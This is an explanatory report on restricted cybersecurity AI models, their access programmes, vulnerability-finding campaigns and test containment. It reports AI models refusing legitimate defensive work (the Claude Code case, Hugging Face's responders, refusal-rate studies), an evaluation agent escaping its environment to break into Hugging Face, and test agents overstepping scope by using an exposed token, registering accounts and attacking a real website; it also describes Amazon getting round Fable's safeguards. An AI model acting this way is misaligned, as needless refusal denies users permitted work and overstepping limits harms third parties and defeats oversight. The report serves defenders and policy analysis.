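For many of these controls, the AI company relies on an attestation, the customer's formal statement that they are in place, which is weaker evidence than an inspection. The company can withdraw access over a false attestation, but only once someone notices it. Anthropic enforces some settings directly. In its developer console, a workspace can't use the programme until it meets the requirements, and if a Red Team customer exceeds its 75 seats, all its workspaces lose access until the number comes down.

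Both companies also monitor use after approval. A request to test a login page may look ordinary by itself but would be suspicious as one of fifty aimed at unrelated companies, and the provider can see that pattern only if it keeps records. Anthropic therefore requires data retention by default, and human review of requests that its automated systems flag. In October, Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that sells access to Claude, didn't support that review, so Anthropic limited the programme there to customers with an exemption from data retention.

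Security teams have good reason to dislike data retention, because their requests may describe unfixed flaws. Some organisations with an existing exemption can use Anthropic's programme without retention. Anthropic also plans to let eligible customers keep the records in cloud storage they control. OpenAI handles retention separately from Daybreak approval. An organisation that has arranged for OpenAI not to retain its data must set up an additional system, Private Safety Processing, before using GPT-6 Cyber.

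None of these measures can confirm that a target's owner has agreed to a test. OpenAI and Anthropic both make the customer responsible for that.

### The role of governments

The US government has affected who could use Mythos. On 22 June, Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) described Anthropic as still "in limbo" with the government. Moon's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026) reported that Anthropic began restoring access for selected organisations later that week, after getting the government's permission. Vetted customers had therefore lost access to a model that Anthropic was willing to give them. CyberMaterial reported that OpenAI was also discussing its cyber model's capabilities and future releases with the government that month.

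Anthropic now reviews every new application for Specialized Access, its highest tier, "in collaboration with the US government", and gives no target for how long this takes. It's unclear from this wording whether officials can veto an applicant or only advise. Anthropic doesn't describe government involvement in reviewing applications for Defense or Red Team Access, which cover most security work.

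Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad. For now, a European power company that wants its red team to use Specialized Access on its own grid must go through a review involving a foreign government.

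## What have security teams with access found and fixed?

Security teams using restricted models have found thousands of serious flaws in operating systems, browsers, databases and phones. How many have been fixed is much less clear, because the companies running these campaigns publish more about discoveries than about repairs. Some totals include every flaw that a team rated as serious, while others include only flaws with a working exploit.

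### Project Glasswing

The largest total comes from Project Glasswing, in which about 50 organisations began scanning their own code with Claude Mythos Preview in April. When Anthropic added about 150 more organisations, it reported that the first group had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 2 June. That is an average of about 200 each, but a company like Microsoft has far more code to scan than most of the others.

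The partners worked with third parties to triage the model's findings, but Anthropic didn't say in its announcement how many of the 10,000 anyone reproduced or exploited. The severity ratings can't replace those counts, because they are a poor guide to whether an exploit will work. Anthropic also didn't say how many of the flaws the partners had fixed.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Flaws in a company's private code rarely get a CVE number. Outsiders can later use the hashes Anthropic published in April to confirm the details of particular flaws, but not a total of 10,000. There is also no comparison group. Glasswing's partners include some of the best-funded security teams in the world, and they would have found some of these flaws with older tools.

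The total may also leave out flaws caught before release. Many partners use Mythos Preview to check new code, and a flaw caught at that stage never reaches a customer or needs a security update.

Anthropic says the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. Nicholas Carlini, one of its researchers, had already run into this problem in the spring. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to find several remotely exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel, one of them dating from 2003. According to mathewsachin (2026), he had hundreds more possible bugs that he hadn't had time to validate.

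### V8 and OpenAI's other targets

CVE-2026-15903, the flaw in Chrome's V8 JavaScript engine, is a much smaller result, but the evidence for it is much better. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6-Cyber on V8, and the model chained two flaws together. OpenAI's researchers validated both before reporting them to Google, which fixed the one in the compiler and gave it a CVE number. Google had no reason to patch code that worked, so its fix is stronger evidence than a count from the company that sells the model. But this is one success that OpenAI chose to publish, and it doesn't show how many false leads the researchers had to discard.

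OpenAI's researchers had reported five exploitable V8 flaws by June, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). Three of them were reported and fixed within days of the faulty code being added. New Chrome code usually spends weeks in test versions, so most users probably never ran the code containing those three flaws.

OpenAI has published shorter accounts of several other campaigns:

| Target | Month | What OpenAI counted | Evidence or status |
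|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | June | Hundreds of suspected flaws | 24 exploits giving full control, 8 programs that leak memory addresses |
| FreeBSD | June | 34 flaws | Confirmed by researchers; 7 proofs of concept giving higher privileges |
| OpenBSD | June | One 23-year-old flaw | Reproduced by researchers, who confirmed it could give full control |
| Safari | June | Over 10 exploitable flaws, in about a week | Reported |
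| A mobile operating system | August | At least 5 flaws | Disclosure under way |
| A database | August | 3 critical flaws | Disclosure under way |
| An operating system kernel | August | Over 400 flaws | Disclosure under way |

OpenAI didn't name the three August targets. That protects their users until fixes are ready, but nobody outside the disclosure process can test the claims. The rows also can't be added together, because the unnamed kernel may be Linux and the same flaws may appear in more than one campaign.

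Customers have published less. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, said that GPT-5.6-Cyber had finished in under a day work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. His statement is a testimonial from OpenAI's launch announcement, and it compares the model with older models rather than with SpecterOps' own staff.

### Firefox

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has received reports from both companies. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6, a general model, found a set of flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, and Mozilla patched all of them in Firefox 148. This is one of the few cases where every flaw found was fixed.

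During safety tests, GPT-5.5 found a flaw in how Firefox handles WebAssembly, a format for running compiled programs in a browser. Mozilla patched it as CVE-2026-8390 two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that pays hackers for new exploits against up-to-date products. OpenAI reports that the patch led five of the six registered Firefox entries to withdraw, and that nobody successfully demonstrated a Firefox exploit at the event. If, as seems likely, those teams had built their exploits on the same flaw, then several groups outside the AI companies already knew of it and the patch removed a real danger.

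In the largest Firefox campaign, in November, OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to look for new flaws and counted 81 that Mozilla rated high severity. It also showed that 30 known flaws were more serious than people had thought. OpenAI gave Mozilla's engineers the model's evidence, repeatable tests and proposed fixes, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026).

The rating is useful evidence because it came from the maintainer, although it was OpenAI that made it public. Mozilla began adding fixes soon after it received the reports and was distributing updates by 7 November, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Neither statement shows how many of the 81 flaws Mozilla has fixed.

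Mozilla's own advisory would be the obvious place to check the figure of 81. Bot Mutiny repeats a report by Crypto Briefing that Mozilla credited OpenAI in the advisory for Firefox 159, but did not check the advisory. A credit would confirm that OpenAI reported real flaws, but it might not confirm the figure, because Mozilla often groups several memory bugs under one CVE number.

### Patch the Planet

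In June, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet, which helps open-source projects find and repair flaws. Trail of Bits assigned engineers to work full-time with Codex and GPT-5.5-Cyber on 19 projects, including the Python programming language and the data transfer tool cURL. The engineers first asked each project's maintainers what help they wanted.

In one of their methods, the system takes a past CVE, works out the coding mistake behind it, and searches other projects for the same mistake. Separate AI judges then look for false positives and duplicates, and an engineer confirms whatever is left. If someone had already reported the caption flaw in the printing company's parser, this search might find other parsers that copy a caption without checking its length.

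The engineers also used GPT-5.5-Cyber to build a set of fuzzing tools covering dozens of entry points, which took less than a day. Trail of Bits estimates that building them by hand would have taken at least several weeks, though it did not measure this. The projects can keep using the tools after the engineers leave.

An engineer reviewed each suspected flaw by hand before it reached a maintainer. The engineers reproduced the evidence, checked the finding against the project's documentation, removed duplicates and reassessed the severity. OpenAI says this review was essential because the models "produce a high volume of false positives". It didn't publish the false-positive rate, which would help teams estimate how many reviewers they need.

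In its first week, the programme found hundreds of bugs, produced 64 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and filed 51 issues, according to CyberMaterial. The Executive Brief's *OpenAI upgrades GPT-5.5-Cyber, boosts exploit success, and launches Patch the Planet* attributes these counts to Trail of Bits. OpenAI says maintainers merged "dozens" of patches.

These numbers allow only a rough estimate of the share fixed. If "hundreds" means at least 200 and maintainers merged all 64 proposed changes, they had fixed at most 32%. If it means 500 and they merged 24, the share was about 5%. Either would be a respectable result for a week's work, especially since many findings were still in private disclosure. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that more than 30 projects have since committed to take part, so later figures should be more informative.

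### The Linux run, step by step

OpenAI's run on the Linux kernel, which it described in November, shows most clearly how many findings drop out at each step. AI agents did the work in stages, as Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, explains:

1. Scout agents searched millions of lines of code for parts worth examining.
2. Analyst agents read those parts and flagged suspicious logic.
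3. Triage agents started isolated virtual machines and tried to trigger each suspected flaw.
4. Exploit agents tried to turn the confirmed flaws into working attacks against modern protections, including random memory addresses and a rule that stops the kernel from running instructions stored in an ordinary program's memory.
5. The system wrote candidate patches for people to review.

The exploits all achieve local privilege escalation, which gives someone who can already run programs on a machine complete control of it. To use one against the printing company, an attacker on the internet would first need a way to run programs on its server. They could get this by taking over the photograph parser, which runs under a limited account, and then use the exploit to take over the whole server.

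OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that one run "validated and generated patches for 948" vulnerabilities. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, describes working exploits for 948 distinct flaws. So the system produced a working exploit and a candidate patch for each flaw. Leong says that the system "found and fixed" nearly 1,000 flaws, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, also describes them as patched, but a generated patch doesn't fix Linux until a maintainer accepts it.

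OpenAI has sent 304 critical findings to Linux's developers with proposed fixes, according to InternetUA. The run cost $1.2 million at API prices, which gives these figures if the 304 all came from the 948:

| Step | Flaws | Lost since previous step | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered in a virtual machine | 1,724 | – | about $700 |
| Exploited for complete control | 948 | 776 (45%) | about $1,270 |
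| Disclosed with a candidate patch | 304 | 644 (68%) | about $3,950 |

Kovacs gives roughly $1,280 per exploited flaw, which is the same figure after rounding. Each cost in the table is the total bill divided by the number of flaws that reached that stage, so it includes the cost of searching and failed attempts. It excludes reviewers' wages and the time maintainers spent on the findings.

The 776 flaws lost at the first step aren't necessarily harmless, since a stronger model might exploit some of them.

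GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 exploits with the same tools, which is the closest any of these campaigns comes to a controlled comparison, but the cause of the difference is unclear. The system has to find flaws before it can exploit them, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have found fewer. It may also have refused some of the work, as it did in OpenAI's test of advanced requests. The comparison is also between two OpenAI models, so it can't show how either would do against a team of human researchers with $1.2 million to spend.

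Some of the 644 flaws lost at the second step were probably duplicates, since Fadilpašić reports that people were already discussing a third of the flaws in public. If that means a third of the 948, about 316 needed no new report, and the cost of each new exploitable flaw rises to about $1,900. That would leave roughly 330 flaws that were neither public nor among the 304. OpenAI may have sent the most serious flaws first, or these may be waiting for human review. Human researchers reviewed the Linux findings before reporting them, according to the Axios story quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026).

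All these figures come from OpenAI, which also claims that at least 10 of the exploitation techniques were new. But Linux is developed in public, and its records usually include the name of whoever reported a flaw. As maintainers merge the fixes, outsiders will be able to count them and read what each one changed, though they can't do this for flaws that OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

### The work left to maintainers

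OpenAI says that Linux's maintainers are moving quickly to patch the flaws it reported. They already had many others to fix. TechSpot (2026) describes a graph by Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's senior maintainers, in which the number of CVEs fixed per release rises from an average of about 500 to nearly 2,000. A new kernel comes out every nine or ten weeks, so the higher figure is about 30 fixes a day. Linux's developers give a CVE number to almost any fix that might affect security, and many of these flaws are minor, but someone still has to write and review every fix.

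Restricted models account for only some of these findings. TechSpot attributes the discovery of more than 1,000 critical flaws in Linux and other major projects to work with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Groups searching the same code are likely to find some of the same flaws, so a maintainer may have to read several reports to discover that they describe one bug.

Linux has many developers, many of them paid by companies, but most projects are much smaller. SiliconANGLE cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than 10 developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year. If confirming a report, reviewing the patch and preparing a release takes four hours, fifty valid reports would take 200 hours. That is five weeks of full-time work for one person, or 40 weeks for a volunteer with five free hours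 a week.

Maintainers have mixed views. In his April post on Glasswing, Willison quoted Kroah-Hartman as saying that AI-written reports used to be obviously wrong or poor but had recently become real and good. He also quoted Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of cURL, who agreed that many of the reports were very good but said he was spending hours a day on them. Better reports can mean more work because maintainers have to fix the problems they describe, whereas a nonsensical report can be closed in a minute.

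A good candidate patch should save some of that time. Off-by-1 Labs, the research group of the password company 1Password, tested model-written patches for six recently disclosed flaws, including one in the Linux kernel and one in Chrome. It had the cyber versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each write 540 patches per flaw, then classified 6,080 of them. Of those, only 26% fixed the flaw without changing what the program did, according to noze's *Model-generated patches*.

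A bad patch for the caption flaw might reject every photograph that has a caption. A tester who ran only the exploit would pass this patch because it stops the exploit, but customers could no longer upload many of their pictures. The maintainer has to catch this kind of mistake with a good set of tests or by reading the patch carefully.

If OpenAI's Linux patches were no better than the ones in this study, only about 79 of the 304 would be ready to merge. The real number is probably higher, because GPT-6 Cyber is a newer model and people reviewed the proposed fixes before sending them. The study also covered only six flaws, which is a small sample. Still, its result is a good reason to count merged patches rather than generated ones.

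A merged patch doesn't protect anyone until it reaches their machine. DirtyClone is a Linux flaw that gives an ordinary user complete control. Linux's developers fixed it in the main version of the kernel on 21 May, but most people get Linux from a distribution, such as Ubuntu or Debian, which has to prepare its own update. rokosbas' *The Shrinking Security Margin* reports that many distributions still hadn't released their updates when the security firm JFrog published a working exploit on 25 June, 35 days after the fix.

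## How does the split in access affect security organisations?

./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes how a product engineer asked Claude Code in November to look for easy security improvements in a service the engineer runs. Claude found an oversight with a one-line fix, but Anthropic's safeguards stopped it from making the change. Anthropic's verification programme might have solved the problem, but the engineer objected to waiting several business days, sending an identity document and giving up any exemption from data retention to repair a product they already controlled. Claude had also refused to help work out whether public proofs of concept could be adapted to attack the service, and the older model it fell back on resisted too.

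Larger security teams have the same complaint. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, argues that every refusal forces an analyst to do the work by hand, which takes too long during a live incident. The examples include models that refuse to deobfuscate malware or explain a working exploit. Bianco works at Cisco Talos, and Cisco has had Mythos since April, so the complaint doesn't come only from firms the access programmes left out.

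### How often models refuse legitimate work

The most direct measurement comes from *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), which covers three older models, all from 2024. The paper studied 2,390 legitimate requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%. These figures count answers too vague to act on as refusals, so the rate of outright refusal was lower.

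Refusal rates varied widely by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (changing its settings to make it harder to attack), 34.3% about malware, 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities and none about reading logs. A student can reword a refused request, but an agent working alone may fail. If an agent needs one answer each about logs, malware and hardening, and the refusals are independent, it will get all three 37% of the time (1 × 0.657 × 0.562).

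Telling the models that the work was authorised didn't help. They refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of the others. When Campbell and colleagues reworded requests to remove the explanation, the refusal rate fell to 13.7% on the same tasks, which suggests that the difference didn't arise only because students explained themselves when asking for something delicate. They suspect that models have learned to associate claims of authority with attempts to trick them. Requests that both claimed authorisation and used words such as "exploit" were refused 50% of the time, but this is weak evidence because the paper's other percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests.

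*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports almost the opposite. In 400 runs, four models were told they were doing authorised penetration testing, and no refusal lasted. If a model declined at the start, the surrounding program restated the authorisation once and the model went ahead. So this study ignores first refusals, while Campbell and colleagues count them. Most of its models were also small or old.

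Neither study covers the classifiers that Anthropic put around Fable 5, which can block a request that the model itself would answer. The best available figure is Anthropic's own, which is that they affect under 5% of sessions across all users. A low refusal rate isn't enough to show that a model behaves well, because a model that helped everyone, including criminals, would also have one. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) points out that most benchmarks for hacking agents measure skill and neglect when an agent should refuse.

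### The Hugging Face investigation

In July an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) later connected the intrusion to one of its own model evaluations. Hugging Face's responders wanted AI to help them reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team began with leading models from commercial providers, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and quotes a later Hugging Face report that they "refused a large part of that work", so some requests presumably went through.

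The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai that anyone can download and run on their own machines. They used it to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Bianco writes that the switch delayed the response, but Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't mention a delay. Both could be right, since a team can lose time changing models and still finish long before people reading the log by hand would.

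Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. It adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Hugging Face works with open-weight models every day, so few other companies could copy its response at short notice.

### One intrusion, with and without access

Suppose the printing company hasn't yet patched its caption flaw, and its web server starts sending data to an unknown address. The analyst on call doesn't need a restricted model to disconnect the server, copy its memory and logs, or revoke the passwords stored on it.

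She does need to know what the intruder took. If the company has Defense Access or Daybreak Blue and she is an approved user, she can give the model the logs and a suspicious photograph. From its analysis, she learns that the photograph contains instructions to copy the order database, and that the copying stopped after 40,000 orders. The model also drafts a detection rule, which matches the same photograph in the order desk's email. By breakfast the company knows roughly what it lost. It still can't test a complete exploit against its firewall, because that would probably need a higher level of access, so it books a testing firm for Monday.

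If the company has only general access, the model may read the ordinary log entries, but a classifier blocks the photograph. The analyst can cut out the attack code and ask about the rest, which shows when the server contacted the outside address but not what the code did. She could apply for Defense Access, but Anthropic aims to answer applications in two days, so she waits for a specialist who can read machine code instead.

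The delay could have legal consequences. European data protection law generally gives a company 72 hours after it learns of a breach to notify the regulator. A company with access can report which orders the intruder copied, while one without it may have to report that it doesn't know yet and warn every customer.

An open-weight model that the company had already installed and tested might close most of this gap. The approved team should have one too, since some of its requests could still be blocked.

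### Choosing users and dividing the work

A company with access has to decide which staff get it. Senior exploit developers are the obvious candidates, but incident response also requires at least one person on every shift to have an approved account and any device needed to sign in. Hugging Face's intruder moved through its systems over a weekend, when junior analysts may be the only people on duty. Each extra account is another one attackers could steal, so giving the whole department access increases the risk.

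Much of the work can go to a general model. Nohl, in *Beyond Fable*, describes a way of reviewing code that combines a cloud model with a small local one:

1. The cloud model sees a list of files, the database layout and similar descriptions, and writes instructions for each step of the review.
2. The local model follows the instructions, reads the code and looks for flaws.
3. The cloud model combines the findings into a report.

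Fable 5 has safeguards, but it refused no requests when it planned reviews and edited reports in this way. The source code never leaves the company, but the file names and descriptions do, and they can reveal a lot about how a system is built.

Bianco recommends that teams track how often their models refuse. A company that analyses malware all day can't learn much from an average across all of Anthropic's customers, so it needs its own figures for each kind of task. It should also record which model answered, because Fable 5's safeguards could pass a request to the weaker Opus 4.8, and a team is more likely to overlook a mediocre answer than a refusal.

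### When the terms change

A team that relies on a restricted model can lose access for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. In June, days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government moved to restrict that model and Mythos 5. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking for a reversal. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised the letter.

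The dispute began when Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to people familiar with Amazon's concerns, the method let the model write proofs of concept, which is much of what a security team wants from such a model. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, argued that any fix would make Fable less useful to defenders. She was partly right, because after access returned, Anthropic's new classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

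Some changes to access are more routine, such as OpenAI's decision to stop accepting individuals for Daybreak Red. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that fully closed models can leave defence "dependent on a vendor's private allocation decisions". A team can partly protect itself by keeping its test systems, prompts and automatic checks separate from any one supplier's tools, so that it can run the same work on another model.

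### Large vendors and outside researchers

Project Glasswing gave large American vendors a head start. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides some evidence of how they used it, comparing 13 of them, including Microsoft, Apple and Cisco, with Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from its models. Relative to the Chinese firms, the vendors with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per firm each month. They took no longer than before to fix reported flaws.

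The Chinese firms had AI models of their own, so the study estimates the advantage of having Mythos over a weaker model, not over no AI. The comparison is also limited because Anthropic chose which firms got Mythos. The study counts only flaws that became public, and it can't show whether customers installed the fixes.

It is less clear that attackers lost anything. The share of the vendors' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms, but this was because the vendors were disclosing many more flaws that nobody was attacking. The number exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month across the whole group. Mosk notes that any drop in this number should come later, because before the launch attackers had already largely developed the zero-days they used between April and September.

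Independent researchers didn't have Mythos, and those who looked for flaws in the vendors' code to earn bug bounties (payments for valid reports) now had to compete with the vendors' staff, who did. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China.

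These percentages represent small absolute changes. Most researchers report very few flaws, and those who had concentrated on Glasswing code now each report about one fewer flaw every two years. Part of this drop may continue a decline that began in 2025. Researchers were as likely to be active as before, so the market hasn't driven them out. If the shift is real, smaller vendors may benefit, because skilled people are now spending more time on their code.

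### Small firms and shared findings

A small firm without a restricted model may find flaws but have trouble proving that they can be exploited. When Cloudflare tested Mythos Preview on its own systems, other leading models found some of the same bugs but couldn't turn them into working exploits, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. Cloudflare also found that Mythos produced many false positives, especially in C and C++ code, so a small firm given access would still need people to check the results.

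Small firms could benefit from what large ones find, but Anthropic's terms at first required Glasswing participants to keep their discoveries confidential. An Anthropic spokesperson said the participants had asked for this, and they had an obvious reason, since news of an unfixed flaw helps attackers. But if a participant found the caption flaw in a parser that the printing company also used, the company would be at risk too, and the participant might not be free to warn it.

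Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic that no contract should prevent an organisation from warning others about urgent risks. Amid this criticism, Anthropic relaxed the terms so that participants may now share findings with other companies, government agencies, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public, provided they follow responsible disclosure practices. The printing company will still be warned only if someone decides to warn it.

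A company that hires an approved security firm can benefit from a restricted model without being vetted itself, but it has to share the firm's staff with other customers. After a flaw like Log4Shell, many of those customers would call on the same day, and the printing company might have a long wait. A guaranteed response time in the contract would help, though it would probably cost more.

Some organisations can't use a cloud model even through a partner. Nohl reports that many penetration-testing customers don't want cloud services to have access to their source code, particularly in finance, government and critical infrastructure. Anthropic lets some organisations keep an existing exemption from data retention, but that doesn't help a bank whose rules forbid its code from leaving its own machines. An approved testing firm may therefore have to use weaker tools for some of its most sensitive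 clients.

### Countries inside and outside the programmes

Public bodies have also had unequal access. By the spring, the Pentagon was using Mythos to find and patch flaws in US government systems, according to *Computing*. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (Gorsky, 2026) reports that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency joined Glasswing later, but finds no African government, network operator or university among its members. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic didn't name the roughly 150 organisations it added in June.

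Gorsky writes that no decision made in Africa could end the exclusion. That was more accurate in June than it is now, because organisations outside Glasswing have been able to apply for Mythos since October. But Anthropic still considers whether someone could compel an applicant to share its access, and this may count against applicants in some countries.

Organisations approved to use Mythos would still need people to check what it finds, and Nigeria had 8,352 cybersecurity professionals in 2023, compared with 482,985 in the United States. Many African operators with full access would also still rely on a supplier that can't use Mythos to check its own products. Gorsky cites an estimate that Huawei built 70% of the continent's 4G networks, and Anthropic's terms exclude Huawei.

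### Running an open-weight model

A company can run an open-weight model on its own machines without applying for access, and no supplier can withdraw it. This also keeps data private. Hugging Face noted that neither the attack data nor the credentials in it had left its systems.

The main loss is in capability. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models, scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 on ExploitBench, according to Mosk. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1. Z.ai has since released GLM-5.3, but GPT-6 Astra has reached 100% on the same benchmark. These scores suggest that a team developing browser exploits with an open-weight model would give up a great deal of capability. Bianco argues that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, which may be true for reading attack logs.

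For code review, the gap looks much smaller. Nohl gave several models the same review process and two applications, a financial dashboard and a voting site:

| Model | Where it ran | Findings, financial app | Findings, voting app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Cloud | 43 | 26 |
| GLM-5 | Cloud | 49 | 19 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Laptop | 49 | 34 |

These are raw counts, and some of the findings may be wrong. Penetration testers and a development team reviewed the quality of the findings, but no model had to produce a proof of concept. The findings are therefore mostly claims that code looks wrong, which is the weakest claim a tester can make about a flaw. The counts also depended heavily on how the work was organised. Splitting the review into smaller steps raised Claude's count on the financial app from 22 to 43. The comparison doesn't include a restricted model.

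The open-weight models also made mistakes a client would notice. GLM-5 cited results from scans that didn't exist, and Qwen missed a place where the financial app exposed customers' bank identifiers, though Claude missed it too.

There is less evidence on using local models for attacks. McGrath, writing for the penetration testing firm TrustedSec, cites a survey that found only about 25% of papers on AI hacking had tested local or small models. SiliconANGLE (2026) repeats a developer's claim that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, fixed 15 critical bugs for $250 after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on them. It's hard to judge the achievement or the price without knowing what the bugs were.

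Hardware is another limit. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that it restricts local use to small models, which are typically weaker than the leading cloud models. Nohl's laptop model fits that description, but Hugging Face had its own infrastructure for GLM-5.2. A company also needs staff to install the model, keep it isolated and record what it does, because no provider is watching for misuse.

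### How the developers have responded

OpenAI and Anthropic have addressed several of these complaints. Daybreak Blue and Defense Access both cover incident response and malware analysis, the kind of work Hugging Face's responders needed help with. An approved team in the same position should now get fewer refusals, although Daybreak Blue doesn't yet reduce them on OpenAI's strongest models.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also tried to lower the cost of access. According to Mosk, when Glasswing launched, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using its models and $4 million for open-source security groups. OpenAI's subsidised access and Anthropic's free scans also help volunteers who maintain open-source projects. Claude Security is open to companies that would never qualify for Red Team Access, but a responder can't use it to ask what a piece of malware does.

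These measures work best for organisations that plan ahead, because a company that first thinks about access during an intrusion will still have to apply and wait. *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) proposes making the strongest closed models widely available and dealing with misuse through monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response. Small companies would then not have to apply for access, but providers would have to recognise attackers from their behaviour alone. Providers' safeguards failed at a similar task in July, when they treated Hugging Face's responders as attackers.

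## What makes a test environment controlled, and how has containment failed?

The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July was taking a test. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could write exploits, and they got out of the environment it had built for them. A security team that lets a restricted model attack a copy of its systems needs the same kind of environment, usually on a much smaller scale. Each part guards against a different failure:

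| Part | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Isolated machine | The agent takes over the computer it runs on and reaches others from there |
| No open internet | The agent attacks strangers, looks up the answer or sends data out |
| Disposable copy of the target | An exploit crashes the live site or damages customers' records |
| Short-lived credentials made for the test | A password the agent finds also works on real systems, and still works next month |
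| Permissions that enforce the written authorisation | The agent misreads the scope and nothing stops it |
| Review of risky actions before they run | Staff learn about a destructive command afterwards |
| Logs the agent can't alter | Nobody can tell what the agent did or whether its exploit was genuine |
| A way to stop the run | An alert arrives and the attack carries on |

The isolated machine should ideally be a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Many teams instead use containers, which use fewer resources but share the host's kernel. An agent that can exploit the Linux kernel, as GPT-6 Cyber did 948 times, may be able to break out of a container.

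In August, OpenAI advised Daybreak customers to keep the agent away from sensitive production systems and the open internet, and to enforce the scope with permission profiles, which are settings that limit what the agent can do. It also urged them to use auto-review, in which a second model checks any action that needs extra permissions and can block it.

### A test of one web application

Suppose the printing company hires an approved testing firm to find out whether the caption flaw would let an attacker take over its web server. The test might go like this:

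1. **Authorisation.** The company signs a document that lists the addresses of the test copy, the permitted actions, the dates and a person to call. It excludes the payment system and anything that belongs to another company, such as the courier's booking site.
2. **Copy.** The firm copies the server with its real settings but fills the order database with invented customers. It also replaces every password and key, because a copied settings file may contain a working key to the payment system.
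3. **Network.** A firewall lets the attacking machine connect to the copy and to nothing else. The restricted model runs on the AI company's computers, so the program that passes on its commands does need an outside connection. The firm puts that program on a separate machine, where the agent can't run anything.
4. **Boundary check.** Before the agent starts, a tester tries to reach the internet, the live site and the company's office from the attacking machine. Every attempt should fail.
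5. **Run.** The agent gets the advisory, the parser's source code, the scope and a time limit. Risky actions, such as deleting files, wait for approval. The logs go to another machine, and someone on duty has the authority to cut the connection without asking a manager.
6. **Confirmation.** The tester restores a clean copy and runs the exploit herself.
7. **Teardown.** The firm encrypts the exploit and the logs, cancels the test credentials and deletes the machines. It also looks for anything the agent left behind, such as a new user account.

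### Scope in the prompt and scope in the network

Security teams set the scope of a test in both the agent's prompt and the firewall, but the prompt contains the agent only if it is accurate and the model follows it. Tests run by two outside evaluators in July showed how a prompt can fail.

The UK's AI Security Institute began an evaluation on 25 July in which models attacked simulated networks. OpenAI (2026) explains that the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope. The institute had left internet access on so that agents could download tools, but the prompt didn't fully explain what they could do online. It later found 19 events in which models had overstepped the intended limits. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which used an access token that another company's agent had exposed publicly, registered accounts with outside services, and made a server holding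 exploit code reachable from the internet. The server didn't work as intended, and there is no evidence that it affected anyone.

At Irregular, the prompt for OpenAI's models incorrectly stated that they had no internet access, when a configuration mistake had left them connected. One target's made-up name matched a real domain, so a model broke into a real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise.

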